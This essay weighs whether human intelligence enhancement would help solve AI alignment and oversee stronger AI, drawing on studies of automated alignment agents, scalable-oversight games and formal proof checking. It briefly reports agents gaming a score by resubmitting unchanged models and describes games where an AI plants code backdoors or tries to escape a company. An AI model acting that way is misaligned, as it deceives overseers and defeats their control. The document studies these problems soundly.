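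Clever people do not seem better at noticing their own biases, either. West, Meserve and Stanovich found in 2012 that people who did well on cognitive tests were, if anything, slightly more inclined to think that others were biased and they were not. Much of this research used university students, who vary less in ability than the general population, and a narrow range tends to hide correlations. Nobody has tested people at +4, let alone +6. Still, the existing evidence suggests that an enhancement aimed at IQ would improve forecasting somewhat and leave people about as biased toward their own theories as before.

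### The case for experiments and many hands

The main rival view is that alignment advances as engineering does. People try things, measure the results and keep what works, and adding competent people lets more of this work get done. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more promising directions than people to pursue them, so they describe the field's bottleneck as a shortage of human researchers.

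The review *IABIED* compares alignment to building an army that will not stage a coup, rather than to alchemy. Why soldiers sometimes disobey is no great mystery, and plenty of tests suggest that they usually obey. But it is hard to know whether their training will hold in a situation nobody has tested. The reviewer thinks AI safety is roughly where AI was between 2000 and 2010, when researchers knew more than half of the basic ideas they needed but lacked the evidence to pick out the best ones.

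The reviewer is about 75 per cent confident that people already have the ideas needed to reach moderately superhuman AI safely. A promising one is corrigibility, which means that an AI accepts correction and shutdown. The reviewer believes that thinking clearly about it would take at most the ability of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on cause and effect. Such ability is rare, but it is a much lower bar than one or two steps beyond Einstein.

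Slow progress on one approach can also make a whole problem look harder than it is. The economist Robin Hanson once asked AI researchers with twenty years in the field how far it had come towards human-level ability. They said 5 to 10 per cent, with no sign of acceleration, which implied at least another century. Most of them worked on careful models of probability. At a different conference, neural network researchers were just beginning to notice rapid improvement. The reviewer suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares are judging progress on alignment by a similarly difficult approach.

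The coup comparison does not remove the central difficulty. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can tell whether training will hold in an untested situation. Both sides agree on what is missing, but they disagree on whether more evidence from weaker systems would supply it or whether it needs an insight that nobody has had. The reviewer does not claim to have settled this, and also considers it unacceptably risky for unaided humans to build superintelligence, but expects the builders to have help from AI that is almost superhuman.

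### Anthropic's automated researchers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tested part of the engineering view. In August 2026, it compared alignment methods devised by AI agents with ideas from human specialists. The full paper is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The version on Anthropic's research blog has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

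Chen and colleagues chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that public tests can measure, including deception, flattery of a user's false beliefs, and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a way of training a small AI model, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five tests, and the agent posted the result to a forum the other agents could read.

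The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 40 to 70 out of 100 would have closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the tests with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve the model's result on every test to score above zero. They also rejected methods that clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The agents never saw the test questions, and a further test was kept from them entirely.

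The human participants were 28 researchers who averaged two and a half years in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the problems. They could not revise an idea based on how it performed.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's other abilities intact. The agents' leading methods improved results on the hidden test for all ten problems. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

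The agents' advantage is easy to overstate. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, while six human researchers closed 20 per cent. But this compares the average of all the humans' proposals with the best of many attempts by the agents, more than 150 in one run. Anthropic also puts the agents' best method only 20 per cent ahead of the best human one, so the best human idea must have closed about 65 to 70 per cent of the gap, depending on how one reads that percentage. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also inflates the result. Among 150 equally good methods, luck alone would put the top score about 2.6 standard errors above the true value. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and say they do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

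Other results from the study bear more directly on whether alignment needs exceptional thinkers. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two sets did about equally well. The agents were not especially original. On flattery, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own better answers, an approach already published. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum in a test on flattery, the agents' score fell from 23 to 17 per cent, and removing the survey of earlier research cut it from 29 to 21 per cent. These were single runs, so the drops might be partly chance, but they fit the picture of a field in which many competent workers improve known ideas and learn from one another.

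In a test closer to commercial practice, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet's best solution closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

All of this worked because the agents could use a score to compare methods. Chen and colleagues say the results may not carry over to problems that people find hard to judge. Some failures are too new or too rare to have a test, and others may appear only when an AI has worked on something for days. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. They also caught the agents cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in case it scored higher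 by chance.

Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all of these findings, because their argument concerns the case where no trustworthy score exists. But the findings make enhancement less valuable for the kind of work the study covers. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150 an hour, and enhanced people are unlikely to start work before the 2050s. By then, there may be little reason to employ them on anything that a test can grade. Their advantage would have to be on questions where informed people disagree about what a good answer looks like, such as whether reassuring experiments are evidence about a far more capable system.

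### One exceptional person or many

People who expect alignment to need unusually able thinkers disagree about how many it needs. One commenter, in a debate with Benson-Tilsen, guesses that a single version of him at +7 would probably be enough to put humanity on a path to success. The commenter compares alignment to general relativity, which he says Einstein found perhaps three times as fast as the rest of physics would have. He argues that a project with thousands of staff would not have helped, because few people understood the theory even after Einstein published it.

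Benson-Tilsen prefers the example of the Manhattan Project, which brought together many brilliant people to build the atomic bomb. He points out that a lone genius still has one pair of hands and can attend to one thing at a time. People who find better ways of thinking also have trouble passing them on. A genius may prefer to work on something else, and he thinks nobody should force them to work on alignment. He does not think humanity is close to solving the problem, so he wants "lots of lottery tickets", meaning many people who each have a chance of solving it.

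In his lottery comparison, if each person at +7 had a 5 per cent chance of finding the central idea, one person would probably fail, but at least one of 50 would succeed about 92 per cent of the time, assuming their chances were independent. If all 50 learned the subject from the same teachers and made the same wrong assumption, the other 49 would add very little to the first person's chance.

The two historical examples differ in the kind of work as well as the number of workers. Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's main laboratory, could divide the bomb into parts and test most of them. In 1944, measurements of reactor-produced plutonium showed that one of the laboratory's two bomb designs would not work, and the laboratory reorganised around another design. General relativity was mostly one connected piece of reasoning, which is hard to divide among many people. Alignment probably contains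 both kinds of work, so a few exceptional theorists might still need hundreds of people to test their proposals.

General relativity is also weaker evidence than it seems that some problems can't be solved by people below a certain level of ability. Einstein took about eight years. If he was three times as fast as everyone else, other physicists would have needed about 24 years and finished around 1931. The mathematician David Hilbert was working on the same equations in the autumn of 1915, which suggests the delay might have been much shorter. Either way, Einstein saved time on a problem that others could eventually have solved. Saving time would matter less if AI development were halted for several decades.

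### The people who already have IQs of 145

A different objection accepts that alignment is hard but questions whether a lack of intelligence is the obstacle. About 11 million people should have IQs of 145 or more, if the world average is 100, and almost none of them work on the risks of AI. Ten years ago, most had probably never thought about the subject, but the critic who raised this point argues that this is no longer an excuse, and that even people as gifted as the mathematician Terence Tao mostly work on other things. Perhaps good strategic judgement, meaning the ability to see which problems matter and act on it, has little to do with IQ, in which case enhancement would produce more clever people who also lack that judgement.

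The figure of 11 million is probably too high. It would be about one million if the world average IQ were 90, a rough estimate that Benson-Tilsen's readers have also suggested. The objection to the proposal would still apply, because a million people is far more than the field employs.

But the small share of very intelligent people who work in AI safety does not show that intelligence and judgement are unrelated, because even a small share can be much larger than the share of everybody else. If half of the roughly 1,100 full-time staff in AI safety had IQs of 145 or more, they would be one in 20,000 of the 11 million people at that level. The other half would be about one in 15 million of everybody else, so people in the high group would be more than 700 times as likely to work in the field. If only a tenth of the staff were at that level, the ratio would still be about 80. These ratios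 don't measure judgement either, because employers choose able applicants.

Whether someone works on AI risk is also a poor test of their strategic judgement. Many of the 11 million are children, are retired or have no access to such a job. Others have looked at the arguments and think the risk is small, or believe they can do more good elsewhere. Calling all of them poor strategists assumes that people who worry about AI are right.

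Benson-Tilsen's reply concedes part of the objection. He classes strategic competence with wisdom, deep philosophical skill, understanding other people, and organising large groups. He guesses that each takes high intelligence and other traits that nobody has identified. More IQ still helps people with those traits a great deal, but it compensates for a lack of them only inefficiently, and only in people who start with the right ideas. He concludes that enhancement would still be very valuable, and that people should also learn how to encourage the other traits, for example through better parenting.

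His answer is plausible, but it changes who should receive the gain. If only one person in 1,000 at +4 or above also had the judgement that useful work needs, giving 3 SD to a random 1 per cent of the population would still add thousands of suitable people, but nobody would know which of the millions of people newly at that level they were. A programme for adults could start with people whose past decisions had shown good judgement, whereas embryos have no past record and there is no genetic score for wisdom.

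### Two models for 100 enhanced researchers

How much a gain is worth depends on which of two models is closer to the truth. In the *output model*, ability speeds people up, so one very able researcher can do the work of several others. If each SD multiplies output by *m*, then *n* researchers who gain *g* SDs are equivalent to:

unenhanced researchers = n × m^g

If each SD doubled a researcher's output, 100 researchers who gained 2 SD would do the work of 400 (100 × 2²). If each SD multiplied output by five, they would do the work of 2,500. The evidence from gifted adolescents and mathematicians supports smaller multiples, of about 1.2 to 2.5. The last column of the table shows how long the technical field, which has 600 people including these 100, would take to add the same capacity by growing 21 per cent a year.

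| Output multiple per SD | 100 researchers are equivalent to | Years of normal growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 144 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 225 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 400 | 2.1 |
| 2.5 | 625 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 2,500 | 8.4 |

Under this model, enhancement looks like a slow and expensive way to get what a few years of recruitment would provide. This comparison slightly overstates the case for recruitment, because 400 people have to spend more time coordinating than 100 people do.

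In the *threshold model*, people below some level of ability cannot solve alignment, however many of them work on it. For example, suppose the same 100 researchers start at +3 SD on average, with a spread of 0.7 SD, and gain 2 SD each.

| Level the problem requires | People alive at that level | Of the 100 before the gain | Of the 100 after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | 253,000 | 8 | 92 |
| +5 | 2,300 | 0 | 50 |
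| +6 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| +7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the problem requires someone at +4 standard deviations, eight of the researchers could already solve it, and enhancement would mainly add more people like them. If it requires +5, about 2,300 suitable people already exist, and finding and persuading some of them might be quicker than enhancing anyone, though no existing test could identify them. At +6, the programme would double the number of such people in the world and might determine whether anyone solves alignment at all. At +7, the programme would achieve nothing by itself.

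For a real problem, the chance of success might rise steeply over 1 or 2 SD of ability instead of jumping from zero to certainty. It may also be that steady work can solve most parts of alignment, but one or two require someone exceptional. In that case, a larger staff would make visible progress for years before getting stuck.

### Putting the threshold just out of reach

People who favour the threshold model tend to place the required level just above the best people alive. Examples are "one or two steps beyond Einstein" and Benson-Tilsen's target of +7. This placement is convenient for the case for moderate enhancement, because if the level were any lower, existing people could solve the problem, and if it were much higher, moderate enhancement would not help.

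Nothing known about alignment suggests that +7 is the level needed to solve it. If the threshold were equally likely to be anywhere between +6 and +16, the chance that it lies below +7 would be one in ten. An even spread is an arbitrary assumption, particularly on a scale that does not measure problem-solving power, but so is assuming that the threshold is close to +7. The threshold could also be below +6, because the failure of a few hundred people to solve alignment in a few years is weak evidence that no living person could.

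There is one good reason to expect a threshold near the top of human ability. When able people have worked on a set of problems for centuries, they have usually solved the easier ones, so some of the rest may be only slightly beyond their reach. This could be true of famous old problems in mathematics, but it probably applies less to alignment, which is much younger and which few people have worked on.

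The error is easiest to spot when a writer names a required level but cannot point to a comparable problem that people at that level solved and people just below it could not, even with plenty of time. Another sign is that the required level changes with the proposed technology. If a writer thinks +6 is enough when a method is expected to deliver +6, then says +8 is needed when a later method is expected to deliver +8, the writer is basing the number on the technology rather than the problem.

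### Evidence that would tell the models apart

Psychologists could test the two models fairly directly by giving people of different measured ability weeks to work on a hard research problem whose answer only the testers know. Under the output model, less able people should solve it more slowly, while under the threshold model their success rate should stay near zero however long they have. Results from the International Mathematical Olympiad are weak evidence for something like a threshold, because points on its hardest problems best predict later achievement. But contestants have only a few hours, so the results can't distinguish people who needed more time from people who would never have solved the problem.

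The history of alignment research could help answer this question. If several unconnected groups keep reaching the important ideas at about the same time, those ideas cannot be beyond ordinary researchers. The threshold model gains support if nearly all of the ideas come from two or three people and others make no progress when those people leave. This test only works for ideas that have proved correct, and alignment has few of those so far.

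It also matters whether people can check an answer they could not have found. Thousands of physicists have verified general relativity, though hardly any of them could have invented it. If alignment is like that, a single person above the threshold might be enough, because everyone else could confirm the result. If checking is as hard as inventing, nobody else could tell whether a solution from someone at +7 was correct or persuasive but wrong.

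Researchers could test the calibration argument now, without enhancing anyone. They would write down how confident they were in the result of each experiment before running it, then compare their success rates with their scores on difficult reasoning tests. Chen and colleagues already make their AI agents describe each method in a document that the agents cannot change once they know the result. If the most able human researchers were right nearly every time they were confident, and others were not, that would be some evidence for the hope placed in people smarter than Einstein. If confidence predicted success equally well at every level of ability, more IQ would probably not give people the kind of judgement that Yudkowsky and Soares are looking for.

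## Whether stronger people could oversee a more capable AI

A person can often check an answer that they could not have found, and human oversight of very capable AI depends on this. If a computer can do the checking, people need little extra ability. If people have to rely on their own judgement, moderate enhancement would help them oversee an AI slightly more capable than they are, but would hardly help with one that is far more capable.

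### Why judging can be easier than producing

Finding the two prime numbers whose product is 8,051 takes some trial and error, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The search takes longer because most attempts fail, and the checker only has to look at the one that worked.

Mathematical proofs can be easy to check if someone writes them in Lean, a programming language that breaks an argument into steps small enough for a computer to test against fixed rules. The computer accepts a proof only if every step follows, so the checker does not need to be as clever as the author.

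In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude's help, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean. The volunteers and organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it within about a day, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They ran several independent checking programs, two of which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument. Alpöge admitted that he had not yet mastered the surrounding mathematics. Meanwhile, mathematicians were still working through a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous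 problem* reports.

The computer confirms that the code proves the statement written in it, but people must check that the statement means what mathematicians intended. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a partial solution to the Yang-Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical basis of particle physics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* describes how five outside physicists compared the Lean statement with the original problem and said two weeks later that they were satisfied. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the accompanying 1,147-page written proof.

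A written proof may also differ from the one the computer checked. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, along with a computer-checkable version in Lean. A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the two did not match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. The result is probably right, but a mathematician who studied the paper would not learn the argument that the computer checked.

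### How many of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts have been checked

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts about 372 open mathematical problems, produced by an unreleased AI model. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI estimates that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive chatbot service. An AI can now write proofs much faster than specialists can read them.

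Computers have checked less than half of the results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported complete Lean proofs for 42 per cent of them, about 156 of the 372. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave that figure in late November. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

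Confirming this should be much easier than reading the proofs. One manuscript proves a weaker form of the Riemann Hypothesis in 199 pages, but Leech and colleagues say its formal statement takes only nine lines and uses a standard definition from Lean's library. A specialist at +3 SD would probably judge those nine lines just as well as one at +6 SD.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Zvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, notes that the three had no Lean proofs. OpenAI also repaired 14 other papers. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae says outside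 experts detected the error behind the withdrawals.

Those 17 papers are 2.4 per cent of the total, but the true error rate could be higher because hardly anyone had read the rest. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the day after the release that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. His wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years on one of the conjectures that the model had purportedly proved. She told him the manuscript read like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics", although it came with a Lean proof. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), another senior mathematician says he would have thrown out a paper on one of his favourite problems if he had received it as a journal editor.

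Experts had worked through the proof of the weaker Riemann result by 19 October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), which contrasts this proof with other recent AI proofs. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release did not endorse its findings.

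Zvi argues that the model must check its own work fairly well, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and had found few. That was weak evidence in the first week, when experts could barely follow the papers, but it gets stronger as more people look for mistakes. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable. According to Infobae, he also expects some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about those without a Lean version.

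Enhanced mathematicians might read those unchecked papers faster and find more errors. But they would lose this advantage on any result for which OpenAI later supplied a Lean proof, and OpenAI says it will release more of these proofs as it obtains them. They would still be useful for explaining why a result is true and deciding which problems deserve attention.

### Why an alignment proposal is harder to check

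An alignment proposal is a claim that building an AI in a particular way will make it do what people intend. Nobody knows how to write that claim so that a computer could check it completely. A mathematician could prove something about a simplified model of the AI, but people would still have to decide whether the model was accurate and whether the formal goal matched what they wanted.

A mistake in alignment could also do more harm. OpenAI could withdraw a faulty manuscript the next day with little harm done, but a faulty alignment method might fail only once a superintelligence was running, when it could be too late to withdraw anything.

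Even a fairly good reviewer can approve more bad proposals than good ones if good ones are rare. Suppose 5 of every 100 proposals would work, and a reviewer approves 90 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones. The reviewer will approve 4.5 good proposals and 9.5 bad ones on average, so only about 32 per cent of the approved proposals will work.

If a 2 SD gain removed a quarter of the reviewer's errors, as the study of lifespan estimates suggests, that share would rise to 39 per cent. Halving the errors would raise it to 50 per cent. A computer that almost never accepted a false proof would bring the share close to 100 per cent without making the reviewer any more intelligent.

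### How much a fixed gain helps at different gaps

*Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the difficulty of alignment to the gap in ability between a superintelligence and the people evaluating it. It proposes enhancing people far more than moderately, using brain interfaces that let them keep inspecting their own thinking. Moderate enhancement would only narrow the gap, so its value depends on how wide the gap is.

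The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo developed for chess, gives a simple way to estimate this. Each player has a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result. If an AI's rating is higher than its overseer's by some gap, then:

overseer's expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400))

The expected score in chess counts a draw as half a win, but in an oversight test without draws it is the overseer's chance of success. When the overseer trails by 200 points, 10^(200 ÷ 400) is about 3.16, so the chance is 1 ÷ (1 + 3.16), or 24 per cent. A gain of 200 points closes the gap and raises the chance to 50 per cent. When the gap is 800 points, the same gain raises it only from 1 to 3 per cent.

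| AI's lead before the gain | Success before | Success after a gain of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 76% |
| 200 | 24% | 50% |
| 400 | 9% | 24% |
| 800 | 1% | 3% |
| 1,200 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

A gain of 200 points always multiplies the odds of success by about 3.2, but a tiny chance is still tiny after it triples. The gain adds the most successes when the two sides start close together. The claim that enhancement "triples the odds" could therefore be true for every row of the table, including those where the overseer still almost always fails.

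Closing the gap would not make oversight safe. An overseer with the same rating as the AI fails half the time and has only a 3 per cent chance of succeeding five times in a row. To succeed 99 per cent of the time, the overseer would need a lead of about 800 points, and would still have a 50 per cent chance of failing at least once in 69 tests.

The example is in Elo points rather than SDs of intelligence, so it does not show what a 2 SD gain would achieve. If each SD multiplied an overseer's odds of success by *k*, each SD would be worth 400 × log₁₀(*k*) points. As an illustration, *k* could equal the multiple for research output, which was 1.5 with a plausible range of 1.2 to 2.5. A 2 SD gain would then be worth about 140 points, with a range of about 63 to 318.

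At a gap of 200, it would raise the chance of success from 24 per cent to 42 per cent (range 31 to 66 per cent). At a gap of 800, the chance would rise from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent, and to 6 per cent at most. Spotting a flaw in an AI's work is a different skill from publishing papers, so the real value of *k* could lie outside the range used here.

### Experiments with weaker AI overseers

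In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested how oversight changes with ability by having many pairs of AI models play against each other, with one model as the overseer and the other trying to defeat it. They used the results to give each model one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. They compared these with a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two AI answers.

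They expected performance to have three stages. A model below some minimum level of general ability plays no better as it improves. Above that level, each extra point of general ability adds a fixed number of points to its rating in the game. Once the model has mastered the game, further ability adds nothing. If *g* is general ability, *g*₁ the minimum and *g*₂ the level at which the model has mastered the game, then between *g*₁ and *g*₂:

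rating in the game = lowest rating + slope × (*g* − *g*₁)

They first tried this on a counting game in which two players take turns adding between one and four to a total, and the first to reach 21 wins. The player who goes first can always win by bringing the total to 1, 6, 11, 16 and then 21. The models' results followed the three stages, and greater ability stopped helping once a model had found this strategy. A child who knew it and moved first would beat a superintelligence. Checking a proof in Lean also works however clever the proof's author is.

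The four main games were closer to real oversight. In Mafia, five villagers talk and vote to find one hidden enemy. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers over three rounds and a judge picks one. In Backdoor Code, one model plants a hidden fault in a program and another inspects it. In Wargames, a simulated story, one AI tries to escape from a company, another tries to stop it, and a third model decides what happens.

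| Game | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Both sides improve, opponents faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Overseers improve, opponents barely change | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate looks much better than it is, because a judge could be right half the time by guessing, which wasn't possible in the other three games. In all four, the estimated chance of success generally falls as the capability gap grows.

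The slopes are more encouraging for enhancement, because in three of the four games an extra point of general ability helped the overseer more than the opponent. With a slope of 0.5, a 200-point gain in general ability would add 100 points in the game. For an overseer who started 200 points behind in the game, that would raise the success rate from 24 to 36 per cent. With a slope of 1.5, the same gain would add 300 points and raise the success rate to 64 per cent. An overseer still below the minimum level after the gain would not improve.

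More capable judges did better on three of the four sets of debate questions, but did about the same on the fourth, a set of yes-or-no questions. Engels and colleagues cite earlier studies, including Khan et al. (2024) and Kenton et al. (2024), in which judges could become more accurate by interacting with a stronger AI. Those studies tested only a few models and did not directly compare different judges.

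The success rates in the table come from lines fitted to the results, not from a direct count of wins. This matters for Backdoor Code, where even the strongest opponents did not win much more than half their games against the weakest inspectors, yet the estimate gives the inspector only a 10 per cent chance at a gap of 400. More capable opponents were more likely to produce a program that worked, but they did not hide faults better.

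All the players were language models instructed to play a part, and the tasks were much simpler than real oversight, with planted faults that people would often find obvious. A person who gains 2 SD may also improve in different ways from a language model that moves up a public ranking. The experiments suggest that greater ability helps overseers on many tasks, but they do not show how much a gain of 1 SD would help a person.

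### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Overseers can also become more capable by learning from the stronger system. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a way to extract chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that became stronger than any human by playing against itself. The concepts seemed to go beyond existing human knowledge. Four top grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four became better at solving such positions.

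The chess program AlphaZero had found ideas that people had missed in centuries of play, but grandmasters could learn some of them without any enhancement. This is good evidence that the best human players had not reached the limit of what they could understand. If alignment researchers could extract ideas from AI in the same way, they might not need to discover those ideas themselves.

The study had only four participants, all grandmasters, so it cannot show whether a stronger player would learn more or whether a club player could learn the same concepts. The grandmasters got better at solving particular positions, which is a much narrower skill than judging all of AlphaZero's decisions or beating it in a game.

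Chess lessons are also easy to test, because a strong program can show whether a proposed move works. An alignment researcher who learned a new idea from an AI would have no such test. Understanding the idea would not be enough to tell whether it was a real insight or a persuasive mistake of the kind that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

### A cleverer overseer or an AI assistant

AI can also help people to oversee other AI. It can summarise long records, look for errors or argue against a proposed answer while a person makes the final decision. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, argue that alignment requires amplifying human judgement, because AI produces more and more behaviour to monitor and often works beyond the expertise of unaided people. They list five weaknesses in human supervision:

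- judgement that is biased and depends on context
- disagreement about values
- limited attention and speed
- difficulty in reasoning about what would have happened otherwise
- difficulty in verifying work beyond one's expertise

Higher intelligence should help most with the last two. It does little to resolve disagreement over values, and the evidence on whether it reduces bias towards one's own ideas is discouraging. When the problem is limited attention, AI assistance has a clear advantage over enhancement. If an AI takes a million actions a day and 100 overseers can each read 200 of them, the overseers will see 2 per cent. Enhancement that made them 2.25 times as fast would raise that to 4.5 per cent.

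Now suppose an AI filter chooses which 20,000 actions the original overseers read, so that they see 60 per cent of the harmful ones without reading any faster. If they recognise half of the harmful actions they see, they will catch 30 per cent of the total. Improving their judgement so that they recognise three quarters would raise this to 45 per cent. Because the two rates multiply, a better filter makes a cleverer overseer more valuable, and vice versa.

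AI assistance can also divide a large gap in ability into smaller ones. Engels and colleagues study a chain in which people or a trusted AI oversee a slightly stronger AI, which then oversees a stronger one, and so on, with every step having to succeed. If each side's rating in the oversight game rises one for one with its general ability, the chain helps only when the game favours the overseer at equal ability.

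For example, suppose the game gives the overseer an advantage of 400 points and the AI leads by 800 points in general ability. An ordinary overseer acting alone is effectively 400 points behind and succeeds 9 per cent of the time. In a chain of four, each overseer faces a system only 200 points more capable, so the 400-point advantage puts the overseer effectively 200 points ahead, and each step succeeds 76 per cent of the time. The chance that all four steps succeed is 0.76⁴, or 33 per cent. The next table adds an overseer whose general ability has risen by 200 points.

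| Overseer | Acting alone | With the best chain of AI overseers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9% | 33%, in four steps |
| Raised by 200 points | 24% | 44%, in three steps |

In this example, AI assistance helps the ordinary overseer more than enhancement does, and combining them works best. But if the game did not favour overseers, then at a gap of 800 points the ordinary overseer would succeed 1 per cent of the time and the enhanced one 3 per cent, and splitting the task into steps would lower both figures.

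The calculation assumes that each AI becomes fully trustworthy once the previous overseer has approved it. If an early overseer misses a serious flaw, the rest of the chain depends on an untrustworthy AI. An enhanced person would not pose that particular risk, which is one reason Yudkowsky and Soares prefer enhancing people.

An assistant can also give advice that its user cannot evaluate. The Information Age article describes asking ChatGPT about OpenAI's mathematics. ChatGPT called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination", meaning that the model had made it up, and warned against citing it without an expert audit. The user must then decide which AI to trust. A computer check can settle the disagreement if the result has a Lean proof, but the user might need a more capable human to judge an alignment proposal.

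Timing favours AI assistance. People can use it now, and the work of automated alignment researchers suggests that it may keep getting better as AI improves. Enhanced overseers are unlikely to start work before the 2050s. Their 200-point gain would stay fixed while AI continued to advance, so it would help less each year unless a halt in AI development kept the gap from growing.

### Extrapolating from small gaps to superintelligence

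If people can oversee a slightly stronger system, it doesn't follow that they could oversee a superintelligence in the same way, and assuming so is the usual error. Experiments can only use existing systems, so they cannot directly test the largest gaps in capability. Researchers can extrapolate from the results, but small uncertainties then grow very large.

Suppose experiments show that each extra point of an AI's general ability adds between 0.3 and 0.7 points to its rating as an opponent in the oversight game. If the AI and a human overseer are evenly matched in the game when their general ability is equal, a general lead of 400 points gives the AI a lead of 120 to 280 in the game. The overseer's chance of success is then between 17 and 33 per cent, which is precise enough to be useful. At a general lead of 2,000 points, the AI's lead in the game is between 600 and 1,400, and the overseer's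 chance of success is between 0.03 and 3 per cent. The highest estimate is now about a hundred times the lowest, compared with twice the lowest at the smaller gap.

The easiest way to spot the error is to compare the largest capability gap in the experiment with the gap in the claim. An average success rate can hide the problem if most of the tests involved closely matched systems. Someone who says a method "catches 80 per cent of failures" should also say how far ahead of its overseer the AI was and whether the rate fell as its lead grew.

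A large gap in ability does not necessarily rule out every kind of oversight. A superintelligence could not win the counting game against someone who moved first and knew the strategy. If researchers found a similarly reliable method of oversight, people would need only enough ability to carry it out correctly, however large the AI's lead. A gain of 1 or 2 SD might then help more with inventing the method than with using it.

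## Whether they could hold their own in open contest

Oversight depends on people still being able to correct an AI or switch it off. In an open contest, the AI works against them, and people could lose simply because they are slower or fewer. A gain of one to three standard deviations would probably make no difference against a superintelligence. It might matter against an AI only slightly ahead of the best people, while people still control the computers it runs on.

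### The case that the gap is too wide

Yudkowsky has long drawn intelligence as a line with a village idiot and Einstein almost side by side. *The range of human intelligence*, from AI Impacts, a research project on the pace of AI progress, reproduces his drawing and the reasoning behind it. The reasoning is that all human brains are nearly identical compared with those of other animals, so the whole human range may be a short stretch of a very long scale. If a superintelligence is far along that scale, raising a person's intelligence by two standard deviations hardly changes the distance between them.

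AI also has advantages that a higher IQ doesn't supply. A computer can run faster than a brain, an owner with enough computers can run thousands of copies, and every copy can have whatever one of them has learned. If an AI works ten times as fast as a person, 1,000 copies would do the work of 10,000 people. If 100 researchers gained 2 SD and became 2.25 times as productive, they would do the work of 225 people, or 125 more than before. The AI's owner could match that increase by starting 13 more copies. Copies tend to repeat each other's mistakes, so 1,000 of them are probably worth less than 1,000 different workers, but they would have to be worth far less to change the result.

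Proponents of enhancement mostly accept that enhanced humans could not compete with a superintelligence, since they want alignment solved before one exists. One advocate of embryo selection said in an online debate that he was not suggesting any amount of genetic enhancement would make people competitive with a misaligned superintelligence. The argument matters more to anyone who hopes enhanced people could rescue the situation after a halt to AI development fails.

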